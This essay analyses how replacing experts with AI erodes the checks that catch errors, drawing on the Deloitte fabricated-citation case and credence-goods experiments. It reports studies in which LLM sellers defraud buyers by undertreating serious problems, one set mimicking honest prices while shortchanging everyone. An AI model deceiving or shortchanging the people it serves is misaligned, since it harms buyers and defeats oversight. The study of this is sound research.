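# Economic incentives when AI replaces the experts who could check it

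## How outside experts reveal whether AI is right

People buy professional advice because they lack the knowledge to produce it themselves, and for the same reason they often cannot judge what they have bought. A patient may never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. A company may never discover that a contract it signed was badly drafted, because no dispute arises. Economists use the term credence goods for goods and services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. People therefore tend to discover mistakes in medicine, law, accounting and similar fields when another trained person looks at the work. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. If they replace the professionals, fewer people may be left who can tell when an AI system is wrong, and it is not obvious who would pay to keep them.

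### A government report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine independently whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients, worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025. The fee was A$439,142, according to *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025).

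Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the footnotes before they accepted Deloitte's report. In a 1 July email that the department later released, an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. None was about the cited works that did not exist.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors in August. He became suspicious of a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of it and the title was outside Crawford's field, so it was, he told the Associated Press (2025), "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He asked colleagues about the titles listed under their names, found up to 20 errors, and emailed journalists at the *Australian Financial Review*. The Department of Employment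 and Workplace Relations first heard of the problem when the newspaper contacted it on 22 August.

Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper reported a worse error in the body of the report. Deloitte had quoted a Federal Court judge, whose name it misspelt, at paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI at the end of the project to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of that court case. Deloitte's own reviewers then checked the output and caught some of the errors. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

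Nobody seems to have paid for the check that worked, as none of the published accounts mentions a commission or a fee. Rudge had a university post, his colleagues answered a question at the door, and the reporters were doing their ordinary jobs. The discovery also took some luck, because Rudge happened to work at the same university as a real author to whom the software had attributed a nonexistent book. Deloitte repaid the department A$97,587, about 22 per cent of its fee for the report.

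### What makes a check independent

Rudge made an outside check, meaning a judgment of an AI system's output by someone who neither made nor sold it. The checker may be a person, a firm or another system. Deloitte's in-house review and its later review under its Chief Risk Officer do not qualify. After the later review, the firm said its findings and recommendations were unchanged.

Any check needs a ground truth, which is the correct answer, or the best available stand-in for it, against which the checker scores the output. This was easy to get for the invented book, because Crawford could confirm that she had not written it. It was much harder for another of the newspaper's complaints. Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under a wrong title, to support a recommendation about software design. The journalist objected that Carney's article argues against the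 kind of system the recommendation describes. Deloitte answered that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and the objection misguided. Settling this dispute requires someone to read Carney and understand welfare administration, rather than just search a catalogue, and two competent readers might still disagree.

A good check needs two kinds of independence. One is independence of interest, which means that the checker gains nothing from one verdict rather than another. Deloitte lacked it, but buyers can lack it too, once they have publicly relied on a report. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported that Deloitte had helped a government in Canada write its response to a news outlet's investigation of a $1.6 million report. A checker may also profit from finding errors. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman,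 2026) recounted that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, exposed its fabricated citations. GPTZero was right about the citations, but each such find also advertises its product.

A checker's errors are independent of an AI's when they do not tend to fall on the same cases. Suppose an AI system and a checker each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the checker will share about 10 of the AI's errors and contradict the other 90. If both get the same hard questions wrong, the checker may agree with all 100. The checker is 90 per cent accurate either way, so a buyer who knows only that figure cannot tell whether the check is useful or worthless. Even an honest checker can fail in this way, for example by having learned from the same flawed textbook as the AI.

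### Producing answers and judging them

Experts produce answers, and they also judge answers that others have produced. These two jobs are easy to confuse because the same people do both.

A radiologist who reads a chest scan and reports a suspicious spot on the lung is doing production work. The patient's doctor acts on the report, and the patient, an insurer or the state pays for it. The same reading can later help someone judge a diagnosis. If the doctor has doubts, a second radiologist can read the scan and give a second opinion, which the doctor compares with the first. A company that wants to test an AI system on old scans needs a reference label for each one. Where no biopsy or later scan has settled the matter, it uses radiologists' readings as the ground truth because they are the best substitute available. If a patient sues over a missed tumour, a radiologist testifies about what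 a competent colleague would have seen. The court also needs a standard of normal practice to hold the defendant to, and that standard exists only because many radiologists read many scans.

When experts are paid to read scans, their readings also provide reference labels and a standard of practice for judging other readings. Hardly anybody pays for most of this material directly. A hospital that hands its scans to an AI system therefore saves the reading fee and records no loss, since it never sold the material to anyone. The loss falls on whoever next needs to know how well the system works. If the archive fills up with the system's own reports, a later test against that archive will mostly measure whether the system's new readings match its earlier ones.

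Judging may take far fewer people than producing. A few hundred radiologists who label test scans full time might serve a whole country, and might do it better than busy clinicians whose reports were never meant for testing AI. But someone would have to decide to pay them, whereas today clinicians produce such judgments as a by-product of their work.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that runs from the Deloitte report to medicine and law can be set out as follows.

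1. Buyers cannot judge the output.
2. Independent experts are what exposes errors.
3. Replacing experts as producers shrinks the pool of checkers.
4. Nobody gains enough privately to keep paying for checks.
5. AI cannot supply an equivalent check.

The conclusion is that quality can fall unnoticed. This concerns whether people could detect a decline, so it can be true even if AI systems are better on average than the professionals they replace. The conclusion follows only in fields where all five premises hold. If AI can check work as well as an expert, for instance, people could still detect a decline without the experts.

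The Deloitte case supports the first premise less firmly than it seems to. Rastogi (2025), in *How Much Could Replacing Human Expertise With AI Cost You?*, argued that agencies hire consultants because they need expertise, which leaves them least equipped to verify the work. Yet after the newspaper raised concerns, somebody, apparently on the department's staff, looked up the references one by one. The resulting table marks more than forty of the final report's citations for review, over twice Rudge's count, although many of the entries concern a wrong year or a misspelt name. The check took patience and a search engine, and the department could have done it in July, but it had no reason to suspect that it should. Rudge's expertise made him suspicious without such a search, because he already knew what Crawford had written. The table also has its own errors, such as marking as accurate two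 citations that place the same article by Carney in different journals. And checking references could not show whether Deloitte had analysed the department's software correctly, which was what the department had paid to learn.

Premise 2 is too strong. Deloitte ran into trouble again in October 2026 over a A$166,000 study for the government of Western Australia on merging three universities. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, traced the first public warning about invented references to a post on Reddit, and journalists at Guardian Australia later found wrong totals in the appendix. In the KPMG case, a software company found the errors. As with Rudge, the buyer had not hired any of these finders. It would be more defensible to say that outsiders expose errors, and that expert outsiders are needed for errors that do not show on the surface. All the known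 cases involve errors that do show on the surface. That may mean that AI-aided reports contain few deeper errors, or that nobody has found them, and we cannot tell which from a list of scandals.

The case offers little evidence on the remaining premises. Deloitte's software had not displaced Rudge or anyone like him, so the case doesn't test the third. The discovery relied on unpaid work, which is consistent with the fourth. On the fifth, GPTZero's success shows that software can spot fabricated citations, which is very different from spotting a misreading of welfare law.

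*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a work of economic theory, gives the fullest account of the three. It models two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long the outcome takes to appear. As the gap between these costs widens, machines can cheaply do more tasks that people cannot afford to check. In this account, firms will deploy AI for those tasks anyway, because they keep the gains and spread the risk over everyone else. Meanwhile, automating junior work cuts off the training of future checkers, and using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. The end state, which the paper calls a "Hollow Economy", has high measured output and declining real usefulness.

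Catalini and colleagues think society can avoid this outcome by investing in verification. Their results also depend heavily on the assumption that verification remains limited by human time. If AI tools reduce the effort of checking work about as fast as they reduce the effort of producing it, the gap need not widen. How far they can do this varies considerably by type of work.

### Where output checks itself

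For some work, the argument fails at the first premise. Users can see when a program crashes, whoever wrote it. A small, well-understood program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whether a person or an AI system found the proof. In both cases, the buyer can learn that something is wrong without an expert's opinion. Catalini and colleagues suggest that this is why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds.

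Code and formal proofs are only partly exempt from the need for expert checking, because machines do the laborious part of the check but leave a smaller part that requires expertise. A tax program may run without crashing and still compute the wrong tax, which a tester can catch only by knowing the right tax. A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a person must still judge whether the formal statement captures the question people cared about.

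Professional reports also often mix claims that any reader can check with claims that only an expert can judge. The Western Australian study gives A$399 million as the total of two costs that add up to A$659 million, an error that anyone with a calculator could have caught. Deloitte's client has been told that such mistakes do not affect the modelling or the findings. Judging whether merging the universities would pay off requires knowledge of how university mergers tend to go. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) cited analyses of past mergers that cast doubt on the benefits, and it would take an expert to weigh those against Deloitte's model.

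## Credence goods, or advice the buyer cannot judge

Checking Deloitte's references could not show whether its analysis was sound. For half a century, economists have studied buyers who cannot judge what they are sold, mostly with car repair and medicine in mind. In theory, either of two fairly simple rules can get every such buyer the right service. In experiments, one rule works well and the other has little effect, whether the sellers are people or AI systems. Both rules depend on someone who can establish, after the sale, what the buyer received or needed.

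### What the buyer gets to see

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they pay, but have to try experience goods, such as wine, to judge them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term "credence goods" for two situations. In the first, buyers see how things turned out but not whether they needed what they got. A patient who recovers after an operation cannot tell whether tablets would have worked as well. In the second, buyers cannot see the result either, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. Most of the research below concerns buyers who at least learn whether their problem is solved. A company whose badly drafted contract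 has never been disputed does not know even that, so the experiments probably understate how hard professional advice is to judge.

A seller who knows more than the buyer can cheat in three ways. A mechanic can do too little to fix the car (undertreatment), replace parts that were fine (overtreatment), or bill for a new filter without installing it (overcharging). Drivers tend to notice undertreatment because the car still does not start, but overtreatment and overcharging both leave them with a working car and no reason to complain.

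Sellers respond to what they think the buyer knows. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of experiments, describes one that the two ran with colleagues in Athens taxis. Three undercover passengers took the same route at almost the same time. One acted as a local, one said in Greek that he did not know the city, and one said so in English. Over 348 rides, drivers took both kinds of stranger on longer detours, which made up about 5 per cent of the distance. They overcharged the English speakers on 23 per cent of rides and the Greek speakers on 6 per cent. Most drivers were honest with everyone, although they would probably never see the passenger again and could keep whatever they overcharged.

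### The market in numbers

Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out the standard model of credence goods markets in 2006. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, solves it with small whole numbers that make the logic easy to follow.

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be serious or minor, and the buyer cannot tell which. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and an unsolved problem is worth nothing. The seller diagnoses the problem without cost or error and then chooses a treatment. The thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the basic one costs 2 and solves only a minor problem. Sellers post a whole-number price for each treatment before buyers choose a seller. A buyer who picks a seller has to accept the treatment and pay. A buyer who picks no seller keeps 1.6, the outside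 option, and a seller without customers earns nothing. Everyone cares only about money, but sellers treat buyers honestly when dishonesty would not earn them more.

If every buyer gets the right treatment, it costs 4 on average and creates a value of 10. That leaves 6 per buyer to share, or 24 for the whole market.

With no rule, a seller earns most by giving everyone the basic treatment and charging the price of the thorough one. Call that price p. Buyers foresee this and expect a solution only half the time, so a purchase is worth

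0.5 × (10 − p) + 0.5 × (0 − p) = 5 − p.

This beats the outside option only if p is 3 or less. The seller earns p − 2, which is positive only if p is at least 3, so competition sets the price at 3, and every serious problem goes unsolved.

Under a verifiability rule, the buyer can see which service the seller delivered, so the seller cannot charge for another. Overcharging becomes impossible. The seller can still choose the wrong treatment, and will choose whichever has the larger margin, so buyers can read a seller's intentions off the price list. At prices of 3 and 7 the margin is 1 on both treatments. The seller gains nothing by choosing wrongly, and the buyer expects

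10 − (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7) = 5.

A seller whose prices favour the thorough treatment can offer the buyer at most 10 − 7 = 3, and one whose prices favour the basic treatment can offer at most 5 − 3 = 2. Both lose their customers to the seller who earns the same margin on both treatments.

A liability rule instead obliges the seller to deliver a service that solves the buyer's problem, which makes undertreatment impossible. The seller treats minor problems cheaply but bills them as serious, so it always collects the higher price. Since the right treatment costs 4 on average, competition pushes that price down to 5, and the buyer again expects to gain 10 − 5 = 5. Buyers with minor problems overpay, but they expected to.

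| Rule | Prices (basic, thorough) | What the seller does | Each buyer earns | Each seller earns | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any, 3 | Undertreats and overcharges | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3, 7 | Treats and charges honestly | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | any, 5 | Treats correctly, overcharges | 5 | 1 | 24 |

The two rules work equally well in theory, but buyers need to know more under verifiability. Under liability they only need to find the lowest price, whereas under verifiability they have to know what each treatment costs the seller, compare the margins, and trust that a seller with no reason to cheat will not cheat anyway.

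In this model, sellers may lie but are never mistaken. An AI adviser can be mistaken without anyone lying, and a rule that only removes the reasons to lie does not prevent those mistakes. Liability has an advantage here because it also makes sellers responsible for honest mistakes.

### The experiment of 2011

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this market for 16 rounds, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. They ran 16 versions, with and without each rule, competition between sellers, and buyers' ability to recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The numbers were the ones above, except that a seller without a customer also received 1.6. In the simplest setup, the computer matched each buyer with one seller at random. Without a rule, theory predicts no trade in this setup, because buyers would pay at most 3 and the seller would do better by staying out. With either rule,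 it predicts that everyone trades and every problem gets the right treatment.

With a liability rule, groups achieved 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade, close to the prediction. They achieved 18 per cent with no rule and 16 per cent with a verifiability rule, so verifiability did not help. Sellers undertreated 53 per cent of serious problems with no rule and 60 per cent under verifiability. In both cases buyers earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have kept by not trading.

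Verifiability failed partly because sellers posted prices with equal margins on both treatments only about 4 per cent of the time. They most often charged 6 for the basic treatment and 8 for the thorough one. These prices look fair because, if the seller is honest, buyer and seller each gain 4 from a minor problem and 2 from a serious one. But the seller earns 2 more from the basic treatment than from the thorough one, and so has a reason to undertreat.

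Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either. The theory assumed that sellers who earned the same from either treatment would be honest, but they overtreated about 40 per cent of minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 after the basic treatment and 2 after the thorough one. Sellers who dislike earning less than their customers can equalise earnings by overtreating, without losing any money.

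The verifiability rule produced better results when sellers competed. Groups achieved 34 per cent of the possible gains with the rule and 13 per cent without it, compared with 92 per cent under liability. When there was no rule or competition, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent of encounters, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Buyers knew only about their own past dealings, and a buyer with a minor problem could not find out whether the same seller would have undertreated a serious one.

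About a quarter of the sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although no rule required it. If sellers' consciences help keep such markets going, it matters what happens when AI systems replace the sellers.

### AI systems as sellers and buyers

Erlei tested this in four kinds of market, each lasting a single round. For the AI system, Erlei chose the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the other models available then could not follow the game reliably.

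In the AI–AI markets, the model played all eight roles. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of three settings (no rule, verifiability, liability) and four instructions to the sellers. Sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, to maximise the total payoff of seller and buyer, to care only about fairness, or were given no particular goal. Every buyer bought under liability, but none did in the other two settings, whatever the sellers' instructions. Without liability, prices were too high and buyers expected fraud, often rightly, because even sellers with no particular goal planned to cheat.

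The human–human markets had about 300 sellers and 300 buyers, recruited online. About 66 per cent of the buyers went to a seller when there was no liability rule, compared with 78 per cent when there was one. Only about 30 per cent of sellers planned to cheat at least one of their four potential customers.

For the human–AI markets, Erlei recruited about 600 more people as buyers and told them that the sellers were AI systems playing for a human who would receive the money. The AI sellers had instructions to maximise that person's payoff. With no rule, between 44 and 50 per cent of buyers approached an AI seller. Under liability, 77 or 78 per cent did, the same share as for human sellers.

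The table gives the share of possible income that each market achieved and, in brackets, the combined income of the four buyers and of the four sellers. It covers AI sellers that were told to maximise their own payoff and had no data from earlier markets.

| Market | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI buyers, AI sellers | 27% (6.4 / 0) | 27% (6.4 / 0) | 100% (12 / 12) |
| Human buyers, human sellers | 61% (7.4 / 3.2) | 65% (8.6 / 3.2) | 84% (10.1 / 5.2) |
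| Human buyers, AI sellers | 37% (3.6 / 5.2) | 39% (5.2 / 4.1) | 84% (7.6 / 12.4) |

These percentages include what buyers keep by staying away, so they are higher than the 2011 percentages, and a market with no trade still reaches 27 per cent. The incomes in the human–human row also add up to less than the stated percentages of 24, perhaps because group sizes varied, so that row is approximate, but the direction of the results is clear enough. With no rule, people who faced AI sellers earned less than if they had all stayed away. Sellers earned more with AI than without it in every column, even under liability, where the total hardly changed. A seller therefore has reason to use a self-interested AI even where it lowers the market's total income.

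A seller's prices may reveal little about how it will treat buyers. In one variation, Erlei gave some AI sellers the records of 300 choices from the human–human markets. Under verifiability, these sellers then posted prices of 4 and 8, which give the equal margins that are supposed to signal honesty, and 67 per cent of buyers went to them, as many as went to human sellers. The AI sellers gave every buyer the basic treatment, although they gained nothing by doing so. They had copied human sellers' prices but not their tendency to treat people properly.

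In the delegated markets, human sellers could hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI. A large majority did, and more did when they could also choose its instruction. About 20 per cent of those who delegated instructed the AI to favour fairness, and most of the others chose either their own payoff or the total payoff. Erlei then had 610 buyers choose among these sellers. Some buyers saw the AI's instruction, and others saw only that the seller had delegated.

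Disclosure made a large difference when sellers had chosen the instruction themselves. With no rule, the market achieved 74 per cent of possible income if buyers saw the instruction and 52 per cent if they did not. Disclosure cut the share of buyers who picked a self-interested AI from 53 to 11 per cent and raised the share who picked an AI that maximised the total payoff from 20 to 58 per cent. Human sellers who had not delegated also lost customers, since they had no instruction to show. However, sellers as a group earned most when every AI was self-interested and buyers could not see the instruction. They made 1.9 each, against 1.5 when instructions were chosen and disclosed, so with no rule in place they would have little reason to disclose voluntarily.

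### A newer model and repeated dealings

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the AI–AI simulations with GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. They ran 600 single-round markets, then 16-round markets in which the agents could learn from experience.

The single-round results resemble the earlier ones. Under liability, every buyer took part. With no rule, buyers came only to sellers instructed to maximise the total payoff, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money. Under verifiability, the AI buyers did roughly the opposite of what the theory recommends. They avoided the only sellers with equal margins, who charged 5 and 9 on average. They all went to sellers without an instruction, who charged 4 and 7, earned more on the basic treatment, and undertreated. The buyers seem to have compared prices and ignored what the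 margins implied.

Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and nearly all buyers entered the market, but the fraud continued. Self-interested sellers undertreated almost every serious problem throughout, and buyers kept coming back because the service was cheap. Letting buyers recognise sellers had no consistent effect: it raised buyers' combined income from 103 to 184 when the sellers had no instruction, but lowered it from 160 to 55 when they were self-interested. The four buyers would have had a combined 102 if they had never bought anything.

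Whether AI sellers do worse than people depends on which people they are compared with. Erlei's online participants were far more honest than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei and Meub compared GPT-5.1 with the students of 2011, who cheated a great deal. In the four versions with competition and no liability, the students achieved 27 per cent of the possible gains on average and the self-interested AI agents 31 per cent. Agents told to be fair or to maximise the total payoff achieved 83 and 88 per cent, so the instructions mattered far more than whether the seller was a human or an AI. Neither AI model is recent enough to show how today's systems would behave, but in both comparisons liability filled the market with buyers and verifiability did not reliably help.

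### When skill and honesty do not help the buyer

Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, dropped the assumption made so far that every seller knows exactly what is wrong with the buyer. They put 300 people into groups of three sellers and three buyers. Two sellers in each group diagnosed correctly 50 per cent of the time and the third 75 per cent, but buyers could not see which seller was more accurate. After ten rounds, sellers in half of the groups could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90 per cent. It cost 10 coins a round and added 10 coins to their prices.

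In the first round in which the algorithm was available, 84 per cent of the weaker sellers rented it, compared with 56 per cent of the abler ones. Over all 15 remaining rounds, the shares were 73 and 45 per cent. In the other groups, where sellers could pay the same amount to improve their own skill, the two types invested equally often. Abler sellers probably rented the algorithm less often because buyers could see who rented it and might take it as a sign that the seller needed it. An able seller who went without could hope to stand out from weaker competitors. A second experiment supports this explanation, because the gap disappeared when there were no later rounds in which to build a reputation.

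In this market, buyers lost nothing when an able seller did without the algorithm. In the model, an honest seller leaves the buyer with about 57 coins either way, because the algorithm's extra accuracy is worth roughly what it costs. If the algorithm were cheaper or better, able sellers who refused to use it would cost their customers money. Where customers can learn to recognise skill over time, some of the best professionals have a commercial reason to keep working without AI, which affects who will be left to check it.

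*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which some sellers always tell the truth and the others cheat when it is profitable. A buyer can accept a seller's recommendation or pay to look for another seller. If a repair fails, going back to the same seller is cheaper than finding a new one. Dishonest sellers exploit this by recommending a cheap repair that will not work, because the buyer readily accepts it and then returns for the expensive one.

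In this model, buyers can end up worse off when the share of honest sellers rises. For example, suppose half of all sellers are dishonest and cheat 40 per cent of their customers, so 20 per cent of all customers are cheated. If the dishonest share then falls to 40 per cent, buyers trust sellers more and reject fewer recommendations. The remaining dishonest sellers can therefore risk cheating 60 per cent of their customers, which raises the share of all customers cheated to 24 per cent. Xu and colleagues argue only that this can happen. They also find that better diagnostic ability can make deliberate undertreatment more common.

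People also stop questioning an AI system that is right nearly every time, so its remaining errors get through. But the mechanism of Xu and colleagues requires a seller who notices the trust and exploits it. An AI system's honest errors do not become more frequent because nobody looks for them. If those errors were the only problem, a more accurate system would still leave buyers better off, unless they dropped checks that had caught more errors than the added accuracy prevented. The danger is greater where a company decides how much to spend on quality and knows that its customers have stopped checking.

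### Who can say what the buyer needed

In the laboratory, software enforced both rules for free and without error. A seller under liability could not choose the basic treatment for a serious problem. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to establish the facts. Kerschbamer and Sutter note that a liability rule requires evidence about the outcome, and a verifiability rule requires evidence about what the seller provided. Both are often hard to get. A court can hardly establish whether a treatment cured a chronic headache, although the patient knows. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason. A mechanic can show a customer worn parts from a different car, and a patient cannot tell whether an infusion contained the right drug.

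In medicine, law and accounting, such questions are settled mostly by other members of the profession. This suggests that the rules protecting buyers from bad expert advice rely on the experts whom AI may replace. If so, lawmakers cannot simply make AI companies liable and leave the rest to the market, because after a while fewer people could tell whether a company had given bad advice.

AI may make the verifiability rule easier to enforce, because software can record every question, test and recommendation, something most surgeons don't do. But a record of what the system delivered does not show whether the buyer needed it, and in the experiments, buyers benefited little from knowing what the seller had delivered.

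A stronger objection is that customers can sometimes recognise a failure without an expert. Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026), in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, build their model on this possibility. If the seller applies a basic solution to a severe problem, the customer sees the car break down or the patient get worse, and the seller pays a heavy penalty. But this penalty does not deter sellers from exaggerating a mild problem. In their laboratory experiment, about 60 per cent of sellers who diagnosed a mild problem described it as severe in order to charge more, and customers accepted about 80 per cent of the high-priced offers. An AI system that recommended unnecessary operations could likewise build up a long record of disease-free patients, because those patients never had the disease.

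The Athens taxi study shows how far instruments can replace expert judgment. To detect overcharging, the researchers needed only a GPS logger and the official tariff. To detect detours, they also needed a good route for comparison. They used the shortest of the three rides that had set off together, so they relied on other drivers to provide the benchmark. If a single navigation system that tended to choose detours had directed all three taxis, the comparison would not have revealed them.

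Erlei's disclosure result offers a way around the problem that does not require a doctor or mechanic to judge each case. With no rule in force, showing buyers the AI's instruction raised the market's income by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 35 for liability. Buyers could rely on the disclosure because the experimenter vouched for it. Without regulation, Erlei expects that every seller would claim to put the customer's interests first and buyers would learn to ignore the claim. Someone would have to confirm which instruction a system runs on, but that person would need to understand software and need not come from the profession the system replaces.

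Someone who knows a system's instructions may still not know how it will act on them. In the AI–AI markets under verifiability, sellers instructed to care only about fairness planned to undertreat about half of the serious problems. Erlei could count these cases because the simulation specified which problems were serious. To do the same for a real medical or legal system, somebody would first have to work out the right answers, and even a system built to serve its users can get them wrong.

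## When a check is worth paying for, and why too few are bought

An expert needs time to work out the right answer for a real patient or contract, and somebody has to pay for that time. The verification cost is the cost of finding out whether an output is right, including the cost of waiting until the outcome is known. The verification budget is the most that a buyer or seller will pay for the check. When the cost exceeds the budget, nobody checks the work, and often that is sensible. But a decision that suits one buyer can leave everyone with worse work, because sellers respond to it and because much of what a check reveals is useful to people who did not pay for it.

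### What a check is worth to one buyer

Suppose a company has an AI system draft its contracts. A serious error costs the company $10,000, and a lawyer charges $200 to check a draft. The check is worth buying if

error rate × chance of detection × loss > cost of the check.

The most a company should pay for a check is the average loss the check prevents. Assume a lawyer charges $200 to check a draft and catches every error, and that each uncaught error costs the company $10,000. If 5 per cent of drafts contain an error, a check prevents losses of $500 on average, so the company should buy it. If only 0.1 per cent do, the average falls to $10 and the company should not. The company breaks even at an error rate of 2 per cent.

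Near that point, a better AI system can lead to worse contracts. At an error rate of 2.1 per cent the company checks every draft and no error survives, but if the rate falls to 1.9 per cent it checks none, and 1.9 per cent of its contracts are faulty. Stopping the checks saves the company money, because errors now cost it $190 a draft on average and a check would cost $200, but anyone else who relies on the contracts is worse off. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives such jumps from a more general model, in which a worker can hand a task to AI and choose how carefully to check the result. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch between doing the task alone, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any.

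A company can also choose how much checking to buy. Suppose the lawyer can read a draft several times, and each reading costs $25 and catches half of the remaining errors. Another reading is then worth buying as long as more than 0.5 per cent of drafts still contain an error. If the AI system starts with errors in 6.4 per cent of drafts, the company buys four readings and ends at 0.4 per cent. If a better system starts at 1.6 per cent, the company buys two readings and also ends at 0.4 per cent. The better system saves the company $50 a draft but leaves the error rate in the final contracts unchanged.

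*Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the time that AI saves, predicts this pattern for workers who judge the error rate correctly and still find checking worthwhile. It also predicts that making outputs easier to check would reduce both the time spent checking and the errors that escape. In the example, if each $25 reading caught three quarters of the remaining errors, the company would buy three readings and cut its error rate from 6.4 to 0.1 per cent. These predictions assume that the chance of finding an error stays constant as the check goes on. If it rises or falls, the share that escapes does change with the quality of the AI.

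The chance of catching an error may depend on the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review of AI output, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking very accurate output can become more expensive. Suppose the error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent and the lawyer, who now seldom finds anything, catches 60 per cent of errors instead of 90. The value of a check drops from $450 to $150, below its price. If the lawyer still caught 90 per cent, the value would be $225 and the check would still be worth buying. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

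### Nobody learns the error rate without checking

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows how often the system errs. In practice, as *Counting the Bandages* notes, it can find out only by checking some of the work. If a lawyer checks 150 randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent. At $200 a draft, that costs $30,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 drafts with no errors, which would cost $600,000 to check. It might have to start again when the developer changes the system.

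Few users are likely to do this. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents said they adjusted their checks to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. After a run of good results, further checks seemed less valuable to them. This roughly matches the formula, but some judged success by whether the output looked plausible or the program ran. A series of such successes is weak evidence about hidden errors.

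People respond to the other terms of the formula too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which participants engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Sellers can also influence what buyers believe. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic claims based on benchmark scores can lead users to check less or stop altogether. It presents occasional checks of a very accurate system mainly as a way to keep users' trust in line with the system's real performance.

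### When the seller can respond

The error rate is fixed in the formula, but the firm that sells the drafting service can influence it. The firm decides how much computing time to spend on each contract, how thoroughly to test an update and whether to pay specialists to correct the system's mistakes. It may put less into all of these if customers stop checking.

Economists study this with the inspection game. Suppose careful work costs the seller an extra $30 a draft and is always good, while careless work is always bad. A check costs the buyer $200 and always exposes bad work. The seller then loses $300 in total from redoing the draft and forgoing its fee, and the buyer loses only the price of the check. Bad work that nobody catches costs the buyer $10,000.

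Neither side can settle on a fixed habit. If the buyer always checked, the seller would always be careful and the checks would be a waste of money. If the buyer never checked, the seller would never be careful, and it would pay the buyer to start checking. In equilibrium, which means that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both must mix. The buyer is willing to check some drafts and not others only if both choices cost the same:

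share of bad work × $10,000 = $200, so the share of bad work is 2 per cent.

If the check costs $1,000, the share is 10 per cent. In general,

rate of bad work = cost of a check ÷ loss from bad work.

By the same reasoning, the seller will be careful on some drafts and careless on others only if the $30 it saves by being careless equals the expected penalty, which is $300 times the chance of a check. The buyer therefore checks 10 per cent of drafts.

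The rate of bad work thus depends on the buyer's costs, not the seller's. If the seller's penalty doubles to $600, the buyer needs to check only 5 per cent of drafts, and the rate of bad work stays at 2 per cent. But if experts become scarcer and a check becomes five times as expensive, there will be five times as much bad work.

Penalties work better if the buyer collects them. If the buyer received $10,000 for each bad draft it exposed, a successful check would be worth $20,000 and the rate of bad work would fall to 1 per cent. If the buyer instead had to pay the seller a $100 bonus whenever a check found good work, checking would cost more and the rate would rise to almost 3 per cent. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested the standard prediction that fines deter bad behaviour in this game and bonuses encourage it. In the laboratory experiment, fines did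 deter bad behaviour.

In another experiment, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers reward or punish workers after seeing the payoffs. Rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could also use them without inspecting. That may be encouraging for ordinary employment, where a manager sees roughly how things turned out, but someone who buys a legal opinion often doesn't see how it turned out.

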